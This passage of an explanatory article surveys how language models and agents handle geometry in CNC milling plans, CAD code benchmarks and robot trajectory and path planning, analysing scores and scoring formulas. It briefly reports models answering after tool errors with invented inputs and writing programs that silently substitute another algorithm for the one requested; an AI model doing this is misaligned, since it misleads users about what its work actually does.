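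The researchers also ran the standard plan without Qwen, keeping the automatic corrections, and still scored 97.0%. Qwen added 0.35 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.68), improving 43 parts and making 23 worse. It also reduced the gouged area, but only on the ten single-setup parts. On one of these, a deburring pass in the standard plan had gouged 7.5% of the surface. Qwen removed the pass after the first build, and the score rose from 92.5% to 99.9%.

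Qwen scores 7.9% as a code-writing agent and 97.4% inside MillBill, but most of that gain comes from the software, which scores 97.0% on its own. The experiment is good evidence that tested geometry software writes more dependable coordinates than an agent that improvises them. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model makes good machining decisions, because the score ignores machining time, tool wear and cutting speed. A plan that takes twice as long or breaks a cutter can score as well as a sensible one. Qwen may therefore contribute more than the 0.35 points it adds to the score, or it may do harm that the score doesn't measure.

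Separate evidence from Zhou and colleagues suggests that a good list of operations isn't enough, because each cut changes the material that later cuts will meet. When the part of their system that generates toolpaths had no information about these changes, the predicted sequence of operations was almost as accurate as before, but the accuracy of the material removed dropped sharply. MillBill accounts for these changes by planning each later setup on the stock that remains after the earlier ones are simulated.

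### How fair the comparison is

*MillBill* concludes that its system outperforms frontier models that construct their own toolpaths, and the system does have the higher average score at 0.1 mm. But MillBill could simulate its programs, correct them and try again, while Astra and Opus had to submit theirs without any feedback. MillBill also chose its best build mainly by safety problems, gouged area and the same score the researchers used to grade it. It scored 95.6% with one build, 97.2% with two and 97.4% with three. With only one build, its lead over Astra falls from 3.1 points to 1.3.

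Nobody knows how Astra would have done with two rounds of feedback. Qwen failed even with feedback, but it is a far weaker programmer, so its result doesn't settle the question. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) gives closer evidence from an experiment in which the coding agent Claude Code wrote controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to stack one cube on another. The code that located the cubes had a wrong sign on the y coordinate and mixed two conventions for the axes, which put positions 5–8 cm off. The agent received images and logs from each failed attempt, but it spent six rewrites adjusting the arm's movements, with no success, before it traced the problem to the coordinates. Fixing the sign raised the success rate to 33%, fixing the axes to 45%, and a further calibration to 70%.

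So feedback can expose the kind of error that spoiled the sideways setups, though it may take a while. Whether it helps also depends on the agent. When Kumar replaced Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3, Codex solved none of the three tasks, including one that only required lifting a cube. For milling, I expect feedback to help Astra more than it helped Qwen, but *MillBill* gives no figure for this.

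An agent with Python could write its own simulator and compare the cut with the STEP file. That would use part of a $2 budget, and the researchers ran the agents at medium reasoning effort. The budget seldom stopped a run, since all the Opus runs and 98 of the Astra runs ended with a submitted answer. It is unknown whether a larger budget would have led to better checks. Huang and colleagues found that models often wrote tests that missed the behaviour that mattered, and that models more willing to test the running application were more successful.

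The result also depends on the tolerance. The researchers rescored the same programs at three other values:

| Tolerance | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | MillBill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 mm | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.3% |
| 0.1 mm | 94.3% | 83.0% | 97.4% |
| 0.2 mm | 95.3% | 86.0% | 98.0% |
| 0.5 mm | 95.6% | 88.2% | 98.1% |

At 0.05 mm Astra is slightly ahead. This comparison is a little unfair to MillBill, which had planned its finishing passes for 0.1 mm and would probably have spaced them more closely for a tighter limit. Loosening the limit from 0.1 mm to 0.5 mm raises Astra's score by only 1.3 points, so most of the surface it got wrong is off by more than half a millimetre. A wrong axis or a forgotten cutter radius would produce errors that large, unlike rounding or slightly coarse passes.

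Each method had one run per part. A second run could easily turn Astra's 1.1% into a normal score, or spoil a part that came out well the first time. With 100 parts, this variation between runs matters little for the gap between Astra and Opus, but it matters for a lead of 1.3 points.

The programs were run only in a simulator, not on a real machine. The simulator leaves out clamps, the machine table and threads, and its cutters don't bend, vibrate or wear. It doesn't check whether the holder hits the part (proving a path free of collisions is a separate problem) or whether the part fits the machine, and six of the 100 parts are longer than the travel of a typical three-axis machine. These gaps affect every method in the comparison, so they don't obviously favour MillBill, but a program scoring 100% could still fail in a workshop.

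### When the tools are right and the answer is wrong

When algorithms compute the coordinates, the model's remaining mistakes are in choosing what to compute and what to do with the result. In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026), Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues studied this in ultrasonic welding, where existing software estimates from sensor signals how worn the welding tool is. In July 2026, they gave six models access to that software and asked questions such as which of eight welds showed the most tool wear. They counted an answer as correct if it matched what the software's outputs implied, so every error came from the model's use of the software.

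The three Anthropic models scored 100% in the main test, while GPT-4.1, by then an old model, scored 39%. GPT-4.1 typically loaded all eight welds at once, although the software keeps only the last one loaded, and then named the first weld on the list, which looked like a plausible answer. Limiting it to one tool call at a time raised its score from 25 out of 60 to 60 out of 60. Another older model, o4-mini, passed invented sensor readings to a function that takes no input, received an error message each time, and gave an answer anyway.

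The equivalent in machining would be a model that assigns a sensible operation to the wrong pocket. The algorithm would then calculate correct coordinates for an unwanted cut. MillBill is fairly well protected against this because, unlike the welding agents, it compares the simulated result with the intended part as well as with the plan.

MillBill's weakness is that its software can only make cuts that someone has already programmed. The plan for the part whose deburring pass Qwen removed also called for milling the rounded edges, but MillBill skipped that step because it had no routine for it. On the part where it scored lowest, MillBill left excess material on 35.5% of the surface and scored 64.5%. Astra wrote its own code for the same part and scored 99.3%.

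## CAD parts that look right and measure wrong

The milling agents in *MillBill* received each finished part as a STEP file, with every dimension already set. Often a language model first has to create the part by writing CAD code from a description, a picture or a drawing. A wrong dimension in that code carries over into every toolpath based on it, so the milling machine can cut accurately and still produce the wrong part.

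Here is a plate with one hole in CadQuery, a Python library for building solids:

```
result = (cq.Workplane("XY")
    .box(80, 60, 10)
    .faces(">Z").workplane()
    .center(-10, -15)
    .hole(10))
```

The plate is 80 mm long, 60 mm wide and 10 mm thick, with a 10 mm hole through it. Measured from the lower left corner, the hole is at X30 Y15, as in the drilling program in the first section. But CadQuery centres a box on the origin by default, so the same position becomes X−10 Y−15. A model that copied 30 and 15 from the drawing would put the hole at X70 Y45 from the corner, and the part would still look plausible in a picture.

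Two benchmarks published in 2026 test the code that models write to generate CAD parts. BenchCAD mainly compares the overall shape of a generated part with the correct one, while Parametric CAD Bench v3 also checks individual dimensions. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD and 56.9% on Parametric CAD Bench v3. Differences in both the tasks and the scoring contribute to the gap.

### What BenchCAD asks for

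In *BenchCAD*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) released 17,900 CadQuery programs that each build a mechanical part. The parts come from generators rather than real engineering projects. Experts wrote a generator for each of 106 families, such as bevel gears, coil springs, twist drills and propellers. The generators set the dimensions, which for 52 of the families were taken from published standards, such as the drill diameters in DIN 338. The researchers ran every program and discarded any that crashed, took more than 30 seconds or produced a solid with no volume. An expert then looked at a picture of each remaining part.

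The benchmark has four tasks. In the main one, the model sees four views of a part and writes a program that rebuilds it. The second consists of 748 edits, in which the model gets a program and an instruction, such as increasing a cylinder's radius from 4.5 to 5.85. In the other two, the model answers 2,400 numerical questions about parts, once from pictures and once from the code. Counts, such as the number of teeth on a gear, have to be exact, and ratios, such as the ratio between two diameters, have to be within 5%.

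For the main task, the scorer divides space into a grid of small cubes, 64 along each side, and records which cubes each part fills. It then calculates the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (volume that both parts fill) / (volume that at least one of them fills)

Identical parts score 1, and parts with no volume in common score 0. Take the plate above, which would have a volume of 48,000 mm³ without its hole. The hole removes 785 mm³. If the model puts it at X20 instead of X30, each version of the plate is solid where the other has its hole. Both versions fill 48,000 − 2 × 785 = 46,429 mm³ (allowing for rounding), and at least one of them fills all 48,000, so the IoU is 0.967. The same calculation for some other mistakes gives:

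| Mistake | Both fill (mm³) | At least one fills (mm³) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate 1 mm too thick | 47,215 | 51,936 | 0.909 |
| Hole 10 mm out of place | 46,429 | 48,000 | 0.967 |
| Hole missing | 47,215 | 48,000 | 0.984 |
| Hole 0.3 mm out of place | 47,185 | 47,245 | 0.999 |
| Every dimension in inches instead of millimetres | 47,215 | 47,215 | 1.000 |

Leaving the hole out scores higher than drilling it in the wrong place, because a misplaced hole counts twice, once where material is wrongly removed and once where it is wrongly left. The thick plate scores lowest, although a machinist could fix it by milling off a millimetre. If the tolerance is ±0.1 mm, a plate with a hole 0.3 mm out of place is scrap, but the error lowers its score by only about a thousandth of a point. These figures use exact volumes. The real scorer uses a grid 64 cubes wide, so each cube in an 80 mm plate is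 about 1.25 mm wide, and an error this small is even less likely to affect the score.

### Size and orientation

The last row of the table scores a perfect 1 because the scorer centres both parts and scales them to a common size before comparing them. A part that is 25.4 times too big still gets a perfect score. This is fair, since the pictures have no scale and the prompt specifies only that the longest side runs from 0 to 1. But it means the main task tests proportions, so a high score is no evidence that a model can make a part of a particular size.

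Zhang and colleagues list rotation- and scale-invariant scoring among the benchmark's features, but according to their appendix, they use the rotation-invariant version only for diagnosis. The default score compares the parts as they stand, and the prompt requires an exact match in orientation. If a model built the correct plate but stood it on its long edge, it would overlap the reference plate only in a narrow strip, and the IoU would be about 0.09. The diagnostic version tries all 24 right-angled orientations of the part and keeps the best score, which for this plate is 1.

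The difference between the two scores therefore shows how much a model loses by choosing the wrong coordinate frame. Turning the part raised GPT-4o's score by an average of 0.05 when the reference program started from the horizontal XY plane, and by 0.23 and 0.21 when the program started from the two vertical planes. The researchers suspect that models favour the XY plane because most CAD work starts there. The milling agents' trouble with sideways setups may have a similar cause.

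The rotation-invariant score doesn't show whether the model built the part lying down or standing up. This matters for a bracket that a second program will place in an assembly, or for a part whose hole positions a milling program will read by axis, but not for a loose bolt, which anyone can turn over. The 24 orientations don't include mirror images, so a left-handed version of a right-handed part still loses points.

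### Missing threads and blocked holes

Zhang (2026), the benchmark's lead author, writes in a post about it that almost every model got the outline of a part roughly right, but threads and fillets (rounded edges) were missing and draft angles were zero. A draft angle is the slight taper that lets a moulded part slide out of its mould. The paper gives similar examples. GPT-5.3 drew the body of a hex-head bolt without the thread or the bevel on its head. A twisted bracket came out as two flat brackets at right angles with no twist between them. One model gave a coil spring the same pitch from end to end, although the standard calls for tighter turns at the ends so that the spring can stand flat.

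The operations in the generated programs suggest why. Where the reference program used an extrusion, which pushes a flat outline into a solid, GPT-5.3 used one 83% of the time. It used chamfers (bevelled edges) 9% of the time and none of the 25 fillets (rounded edges). Some of these models may not have detected the small features. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 how many chamfers the bolt had, it got the number wrong.

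The failures in the editing task were more like the misplaced hole. Models changed the front bore when the instruction named the rear one, resized two of a part's four legs, or drilled a hole 2 mm off centre because they mislocated a face's origin. The researchers sort failed edits partly by their overlap with the correct part, and an edit must have an IoU of at least 0.95 to count as a misplaced feature. They therefore expect a feature in the wrong place to lower the IoU by no more than 0.05.

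One edit was to a motor end cap, a wide disc (the flange) with a smaller disc (the boss) on top. The instruction was to make a central cut with a radius of 20 mm "through the flange", and in the correct answer the cut goes through both discs. Three of the four models tested put the cut before the line that adds the boss, so the boss closed the hole again. Every number in the new line was right, and the result had an IoU of 0.961, although no shaft could pass through the cap. The error is partly excusable because the instruction mentions only the flange.

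For edits, the benchmark partly corrects for this by measuring how much of the gap between the original part and the target the model has closed:

accuracy = (new IoU − original IoU) / (1 − original IoU)

The unedited cap already had an IoU of 0.941 with the target, leaving a gap of 0.059. The three models closed 0.020 of that gap and so scored 0.34, which describes what they achieved much better than their final IoU of 0.961. The best model in May, GPT-5.3 with extended reasoning, averaged 0.865 over all the edits.

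### Reading numbers from a picture

Models did much better when the numbers were written down. On the 2,400 questions, the best score was 0.838 with the code and 0.587 with pictures. The 0.587 slightly overstates how well the models read pictures, because blank pictures still gave a score of 0.375.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated some of the edits with a picture of the finished part instead of the written instruction. The scores of the four OpenAI models they tried fell by between 0.40 and 0.85, depending on the type of edit, and fell almost to zero for edits that changed a dimension. A picture can show that a cylinder has become wider but not that its new radius is exactly 5.85, so the model has to estimate the number, and 5.6 would be a reasonable estimate.

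MIT's CADBench tests a wider range of inputs, with 18,000 samples in five formats that include rendered images and meshes, which are surfaces made of many small polygons. According to *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026), general-purpose models in CADBench must write each program in one attempt, without tools or a chance to correct it. The metrics include volume overlap, surface overlap and the distance between surfaces. Like BenchCAD's first version, CADBench has no drawings with dimensions on them, so it tests how well a model recovers a shape from different kinds of data but not whether the model follows a stated measurement.

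### From 0.28 to 0.96

The May paper gives two different composite scores for its best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro with extended reasoning. The score is 0.318 in the text but 0.397 in the results table and on the project's web page. The composite combines overlap with other measures, and Gemini scored 0.279 on overlap alone. OpenAI's o3 has a higher overlap, 0.500, but only 5.6% of its programs ran, and its average overlap evidently covers only those.

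By September the scores were far higher. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a BenchCAD score of 95.9% for that model, compared with 83.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 84.3% for Claude Fable 5.1. Stevenson (2026), in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark*, described this as a rise from about 20% in eight months. The 20% figure matches the overlap column in the May table, where most of the well-known models score between 0.19 and 0.28. If 95.9% is also an overlap score, it should be compared with 0.279 rather than with either of the composites.

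Even then, the test may not have been the same. According to a footnote in OpenAI's table, which cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the Claude scores reflect three modifications to the benchmark. Astra's score has no footnote. Anthropic runs its own implementation, and in June, Anthropic (2026) corrected an earlier system card that had described a grading change not yet in use when it produced the published scores. The May models wrote each program in one attempt. Chen and colleagues note that BenchCAD's website has since added runs in which the model can render, measure and revise its part.

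In July, BenchCAD's GitHub page listed version 1.0 as frozen, with 17,900 parts, four tasks and scoring by overlap. The maintainers regrade every leaderboard entry from the model's raw output, so the entries can be compared with one another, unlike scores from different companies' announcements.

Version 2.0 followed on 12 October. According to Chen and colleagues, it added parts and assemblies that the model has to build from dimensioned drawings, and it lets the model work as an agent in a sandbox. Version 2.1 came soon after. In November, Stevenson's *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (2026) reported a core test of 100 cases across six tasks, including wiring circuit boards. Stevenson also repeats BenchCAD's warning that scores aren't comparable across harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its code) or between versions 2.0 and 2.1.

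| Date | Model | Score | Version and set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.279 overlap, 0.397 composite | 1.0, run by the benchmark's authors |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.3% | As run by OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.9% | As run by OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | With three modifications |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.444 | 2.1, in Claude Code |
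| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.835 | 2.1, in Claude Code |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.754 | 2.1, standard harness |

Two comparisons in this table are reasonably well controlled. Astra beat Sol by 12.6 points in OpenAI's tests, and Fable 5.2 nearly doubled Fable 5.1's score on version 2.1 in Claude Code. Stevenson attributes the second gain to better geometric reasoning and the ability to inspect and redo work. Fable 5.1 had the same tools, so the tools alone can't explain the gain. Fable 5.1's scores of 84.3% and 0.444 aren't directly comparable, because the second is from version 2.1, a different and much harder test.

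The scale of the progress on version 1.0 isn't in doubt, but some of it may come from training on the same kinds of part. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on their own parts and raised its overlap from almost nothing to 0.752, well above any general-purpose model that ran reliably at the time. Its composite score on ten families of parts was 0.82 when those families were included in its training and 0.46 when they were left out. The parts are public and developers seldom disclose what they train on, so it is hard to rule out that other models have trained on them too.

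### Scoring shape and dimensions separately

Parametric CAD Bench v3 requires the model to save its part as a native document in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program, with the sketches and features that an engineer would need to change a dimension later. Of the 100 tasks, 30 describe a part in words, 30 describe a part and then a change to it, and 40 supply only an engineering drawing. Chen and colleagues ran 13 systems, each a model paired with an agent harness, once on every task.

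Each part gets a score for its shape and another for its dimensions. The shape score, *g*, combines five comparisons with a reference part, each worth between 0 and 1:

*p* = 0.35*V* + 0.35*A* + 0.20*M* + 0.10*T*

*g* = *p* × (0.5 + 0.5*F*)

*V* compares the volumes and *A* the total surface areas. *M* compares the moments of inertia, which depend on how the material is spread around the part's centre. *T* compares the area of each type of surface, such as flat or cylindrical, and *F* measures how well the centres of the faces line up. *V* earns full credit if the volume is within 0.1% of the reference and none if it is off by 1% or more. The limits for *A*, *M* and *T* are 1% and 10%. Some faults set *g* to zero, including an overall size that is 10% out in any direction, a part in two pieces, and a number of faces very different from the reference.

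The dimension score, *s*, depends on how many of the task's *n* listed dimensions the checker finds wrong or can't find at all. If that number is *f*:

*s* = 1 − *f* / min(*n*, 10), or 0 if this is negative

On any part with ten or more dimensions, each failure costs 0.1 and the tenth brings the score to zero. The final reward is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

*r* = 2*gs* / (*g* + *s*)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers and is zero if either is zero, so a good outline can't make up for wrong dimensions.

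The plate shows why the second score is necessary. With the hole at X20 instead of X30, the volume, surface area and types of surface are unchanged, and the moments of inertia change by less than 1%, so *p* is 1. The only sign of the mistake is that one of the seven faces, the wall of the hole, has its centre in the wrong place. However much that lowers *F*, *g* can't fall below 0.5. If the task lists six dimensions (length, width, thickness, and the hole's diameter, X and Y), the checker fails one of them and *s* is 0.83. The final reward is then between 0.63 and 0.91. This result is more useful than an IoU of 0.967 because it comes with the name of the wrong dimension, but the reward is still fairly high for a part that would be scrapped.

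The checker also allows a 1% error in size by default, so a 280 mm dimension can be off by 2.8 mm and still pass. That error is 28 times the tolerance used for the milled parts.

### Results and zero scores

Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 61.03% overall. Codex with GPT-6 Astra scored 56.87%, and Claude Code with Fable 5.1 scored 56.75%. Each system ran each task only once, so the order of the leading systems is uncertain. The table shows scores on the three kinds of task for Opus 5.5 in two harnesses, Claude Code and the simpler mini-swe-agent, and for its predecessor.

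| System | From a description | Description, then a change | From a drawing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 50.87% | 39.69% | 84.66% | 61.03% |
| Opus 5.5 in mini-swe-agent | 42.79% | 41.38% | 81.77% | 57.96% |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 49.48% | 36.52% | 62.64% | 50.86% |

Almost all of the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 came from drawings, where the score rose by 22 points. Opus 5.5 earned some credit on five drawings where Opus 5 had scored zero. Other systems did far worse on drawings, and the lowest of the 13 scored 8.18%. These results show that a leading model can read dimensions off a drawing and mostly put them in the right place. Opus 5.5 scored higher on drawings than on full written descriptions, but the parts were different, so this doesn't mean drawings are easier.

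Of the 1,300 runs, 393 scored zero:

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| Shape score zero, dimension score above zero | 276 |
| Both scores zero | 50 |
| Dimension score zero, shape score above zero | 33 |
| Run ended in an error | 23 |
| No output file | 7 |
| Scorer crashed | 4 |

Only 34 of these runs failed to produce something the scorer could mark. In the other 359, or 91%, the system produced a part that failed, so checking only whether the code ran would have missed most of the failures. The table doesn't show how many of the 326 parts with a shape score of zero had a badly wrong shape, because a part in two pieces also scores zero, even if every surface is in the right place. Chen and colleagues say they didn't establish the causes individually.

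### The trussed plate

One of the 30 parts described in words is a flat frame, 280 mm wide, 549 mm tall and 8 mm thick. Diagonal struts divide it into 17 triangular openings and one six-sided one, and there are mounting holes around the edge. The description lists 86 dimensions. It also turns the coordinate frame, so that "up" in the layout points along the negative Z axis of the finished part. Nine of the 13 systems scored zero on it. One run ended in an error, and the other eight zeros came from the dimensions alone. Some of the results were:

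| System | Dimensions failed, of 86 | Shape | Dimensions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 0 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Grok 4.6 in Grok Build | 1 | 0.482 | 0.900 | 0.628 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 7 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex | 9 | 0.232 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 12 | 0.445 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 80 | 0.299 | 0 | 0 |

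Opus 5.5 got 74 of the 86 dimensions right and received a reward of 0, while Terra received 0.140 for a worse shape with nine failed dimensions. If the dimension score were the share that passed, Opus 5.5 would have scored 0.86 on dimensions and received a reward of 0.59. Chen and colleagues set a limit of ten failures so that a long list of dimensions wouldn't dilute the mistakes. That makes sense for a part that has to fit other parts, because each wrong dimension is a reason to reject it, but it is a harsh measure of how close a model came.

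A dimension can fail the check without being wrong. The checker measures only eight of the 86 dimensions on the finished solid and takes the other 78 from the sketches and features in the FreeCAD document. If a model calculates the corners of the triangles in Python and draws lines between them, the plate could be correct and the checker might still not find the dimension. Sol's 80 failures look like a case of this, because its shape score was higher than that of several systems with fewer than 25 failures.

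### The clevis

The other worked example is a clevis, a connector 157 mm long with a large split ring at one end, a small fork at the other and a slotted arm on one side. It has 44 listed dimensions, and this time 12 of the 13 systems scored above zero.

| System | Dimensions failed, of 44 | Shape | Dimensions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 2 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.615 |
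| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 0 | 0.265 | 1.000 | 0.419 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in mini-swe-agent | 0 | 0.265 | 1.000 | 0.419 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 2 | 0.264 | 0.800 | 0.397 |

Fable 5.1 and Gemini passed every dimension check, but each had a shape score of only 0.265. The reward is the harmonic mean of the dimension and shape scores, so each model received 2 × 0.265 × 1 / 1.265 = 0.419. An ordinary average would have given them 0.63. Opus 5 got the clevis right but failed 13 dimensions on the trussed plate and scored zero on it, while Fable 5.1 did almost the reverse. With one run each, some of this may be luck.

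A part can pass every dimension check and still be the wrong shape, because a list of dimensions seldom specifies the whole shape. A slot can have the right length, width and depth but be on the wrong side of the arm. Astra, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark 1.3 had shape scores of 0.264, almost the same as Fable's and Gemini's. Five models from five developers are unlikely to make the same random error, so they probably interpreted some part of the description in the same way, one that differs from the reference part. The description may be ambiguous there, or the models may share a tendency to misinterpret it. The description was sufficient for Opus 5 to match the reference.

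### Whether the shape score is fair

An engineer can usually build the same solid in several ways, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing them with a single reference may penalise some. The problem is with *F*, the alignment of face centres. Suppose one model makes a flat surface in a single step and another makes it from two blocks joined side by side. The solids have the same shape, but if the software keeps the seam, the second has two faces in place of one, with centres in different places from the original.

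The formula limits how much badly matched faces can lower a correct part's score. Identical solids have the same volume, area, moments and types of surface, so *p* is 1 and *g* is at least 0.5, unless the number of faces or corners differs so much that the scorer rejects the part. Opus 5.5's shape score on the clevis was exactly 0.500, as was Astra's on the trussed plate. A correct solid with badly matched faces would get this score, although other combinations of values can also produce it. If Opus 5.5's clevis did have the right shape, a fair shape score would have raised its reward from 0.615 to 0.889.

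The objection doesn't explain the two parts with a *g* of 0.265. A *g* that low requires *p* to be 0.53 or less. Volume and area each contribute only 0.35 to *p*, so at least two of the four measurements must have been off. Those two connectors did differ from the reference, even though all 44 dimensions passed.

All 13 systems scored zero on five of the tasks that ask for a part and then a change to it. These five tasks may be very hard, or the scorer may be rejecting good parts. The plate and the clevis are easier to judge because each received one near-perfect score, which proves that the scorer accepts a good answer on those tasks.

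One way around the problem is to test what a part does. In *CAD-bench*, a separate benchmark despite its name, Chen and colleagues argue that rough geometric similarity is too easy to achieve and doesn't capture exact dimensions or the surfaces where parts meet. Its 17 tasks include threaded pairs and gear trains, with checks on the thread profile and a simulation of the moving parts. A nut with no thread would fail even if its outline were accurate. Each part needs its own test, which may be why there are only 17 tasks.

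*CADAgentBench* (Wu, December 2026) returns to rule-based checks but applies them at true scale, so a part in the wrong units fails. Its 200 tasks use real industrial parts and published standards with some of the dimensions altered, which catches models that recall the standard size instead of reading the one given. The best of 11 agents scored 75.0%. Drawings crowded with dimensions remained difficult, even for agents that could render their part in 3D and view it.

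## Robot trajectories and path planning

A milling program can use fixed coordinates because the operator has already clamped the block and set the zero point. A robot clearing a table has to find each object first. Its trajectory, the sequence of positions and orientations its hand follows, depends on where the objects are. The request doesn't give those locations, so the model needs a measurement, usually from a camera. An error in the measurement carries over into every position calculated from it.

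A robot can observe the scene again after it has moved, so how much damage a wrong coordinate does depends on whether the model writes the whole trajectory in advance or corrects it as the robot moves.

### A 2 cm error with and without feedback

Suppose a cube 4 cm wide is 50 cm in front of a robot arm, and the model gives its distance as 52 cm. The gripper opens to 7 cm, which leaves 1.5 cm on each side of the cube.

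If the model has written the whole trajectory in advance, the arm moves to 52 cm and lowers the gripper, and one finger comes down on top of the cube. The program then closes the gripper, lifts it, moves it empty to the box and opens it there. Engineers call this open-loop control. The joint motors still correct themselves, so the gripper reaches 52 cm almost exactly, but nothing checks that number against the cube's actual position.

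With feedback, or closed-loop control, the arm stops above the table and takes a picture. Say the model notices that the gripper is too far out but estimates the gap at 1.6 cm. It moves back by that much, which leaves an error of 0.4 cm, and the fingers now fit around the cube. A second look would reduce the error to 0.08 cm. If each correction removes a fraction *k* of the remaining error, the error after *n* corrections is

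*eₙ* = *e₀*(1 − *k*)ⁿ

with *k* = 0.8 in this example. The estimates can be rough, because the error shrinks for any *k* between 0 and 2. But a mistake in the coordinate transformation, the milling agents' main trouble, can reverse the direction of the correction. *k* is then −0.8, and the error grows from 2 cm to 3.6 and then to 6.5.

Feedback also doesn't reveal errors that come from the sensor. If the camera's calibration is 2 cm out and the software converts every picture into a distance from the robot's base, the second picture gives 52 cm again. If a picture shows both the cube and the fingers, the model can avoid this problem by estimating the gap between them directly.

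### GPT-4 and thirty everyday tasks

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators*, first presented in 2023, Kwon, Di Palo and Johns (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could write a robot's movements itself. Earlier researchers had mostly used language models to choose among ready-made movements, assuming the models had too little knowledge of physical motion to do more.

A camera on the robot's wrist took one picture from above. GPT-4 could call a function that found a named object in the picture and returned its position and size as a three-dimensional box. GPT-4 then wrote Python code that produced a dense list of gripper poses, each with three numbers for position and one for rotation about the vertical axis. The robot followed the list in open loop.

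The researchers took 30 tasks from earlier robotics papers, such as wiping a plate, opening a bottle cap and putting bread in a toaster. They ran each task five times with the objects in random places. Many of the tolerances were loose. For example, a banana counted as "near" a pear if it ended up within 5 cm.

GPT-4 could do most of the tasks. The researchers also ran the 30 tasks in simulation, where they supplied the exact position of every object. GPT-4 succeeded in 57.3% of these attempts, and bad camera data can't explain the failures. Code as Policies, an earlier system that combines ready-made movements and learns from 77 worked examples, succeeded in 22.0%. It was almost perfect at picking things up and putting them down, as in its examples, but failed at everything more complex.

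On the real robot, 48.3% of the failures came from gripper poses that were not accurate enough, and 25.9% from a bad plan, such as closing the gripper before lowering it. The remaining quarter came from badly written functions, objects the vision software misidentified, and camera calibration. In one kind of faulty function, GPT-4 hard-coded the gripper's height and then reused the function for a step that needed a different height.

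Kwon and colleagues also compared code with a plain list of numbers. For simple movements, GPT-4 did about equally well with either. When drawing a circle or a five-pointed star, it succeeded 60% of the time with code and 10% with numbers. If each drawing had the usual five trials, that is six successes out of ten against one. One task was to draw a circle 10 cm wide around the point (0, 0.3), in metres. A program needs only the formulas *x* = 0.05 cos *t* and *y* = 0.3 + 0.05 sin *t* and, as with the ring of drilled holes, leaves the arithmetic to the computer.

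Without feedback, GPT-4 always tried to grasp the bowl at the centre, where there is nothing to hold. When feedback was added, tracking software gave GPT-4 the positions of the objects over time after each attempt. GPT-4 used these to judge whether the task had failed and, if it had, to write a new trajectory. In one trial, it took the bowl by the rim on its third attempt, which raised the success rate from 0% to 20%. GPT-4 got the tracking data only after a whole trajectory had finished, so it couldn't correct a movement under way.

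### Path planning on an exact map

Path planning means finding a route for a robot or vehicle through a map it already has. In *Assessing LLM code generation quality through path planning tasks*, Chen, Su and Cummings (2025) had six models write route-finding programs for a 20 × 20 grid with rectangular obstacles. Each program received the exact coordinates of the start, the goal and every obstacle's corners, so any error in the path came from the code.

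The researchers asked each model to implement three algorithms. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path by working outward from the start, always extending the shortest route so far. The Voronoi method draws lines midway between obstacles and follows them, which keeps the path as far from the obstacles as possible. A rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) grows branches from the start towards random points until one reaches the goal. The researchers ran the programs on an easy, a medium and a hard map. If a program produced no usable path on any of the three, they submitted the same prompt again, up to five times in all.

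| Algorithm | Fault | Models | What the user would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | Looked up a list entry that didn't exist | Gemini | Error message on the hard map |
| Dijkstra | Counted a diagonal step as no longer than a straight one | DeepSeek | A path that is too long |
| Voronoi | Planned the path with another algorithm | Mistral, DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Copilot, Grok 3 | A plausible path |
| RRT | Didn't check the edge of the grid | DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Copilot | A path that may leave the grid |
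| RRT | Made two points each other's parent | GPT-4o, Copilot | A program that never finishes |
| RRT | Reconstructed an incomplete path wrongly | GPT-4o | Error message |

Three of these six faults stop the program or leave it hanging, and the other three produce no error. In one of those three, DeepSeek's program counted a diagonal step as the same length as a straight one. Ten steps to the right cover 10 units, while ten diagonal steps, alternately up and down, end at the same point but cover 14.1. The program counted both routes as 10, so it could return the longer one. This happened when the prompt specified only a path. When it specified the shortest path, DeepSeek's program calculated the lengths correctly, and every model except Gemini found the shortest path on all three maps.

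None of the models implemented the Voronoi method correctly. Its standard Python library treats obstacles as points, and adapting it to rectangles takes several extra steps. Five models either drew a wrong diagram or imported the library without using it and planned the route with Dijkstra's algorithm or the related, faster A*. The resulting path reaches the goal, but it can run much closer to the obstacles than a Voronoi path would. Someone who chose the method to keep a drone well clear of buildings wouldn't get that clearance, and the program wouldn't warn them. Gemini's Voronoi and RRT programs produced only nonsense.

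Grok 3 wrote a correct RRT program that reached the goal on every map in all 100 runs, so a good model could do the task in April 2025. The models could not run their code or read its error messages. An agent in late 2026 could do both, but it would still need a test for faults that raise no error, such as a check that every point of the path lies between 0 and 20.

### Driving the joints or supervising a controller

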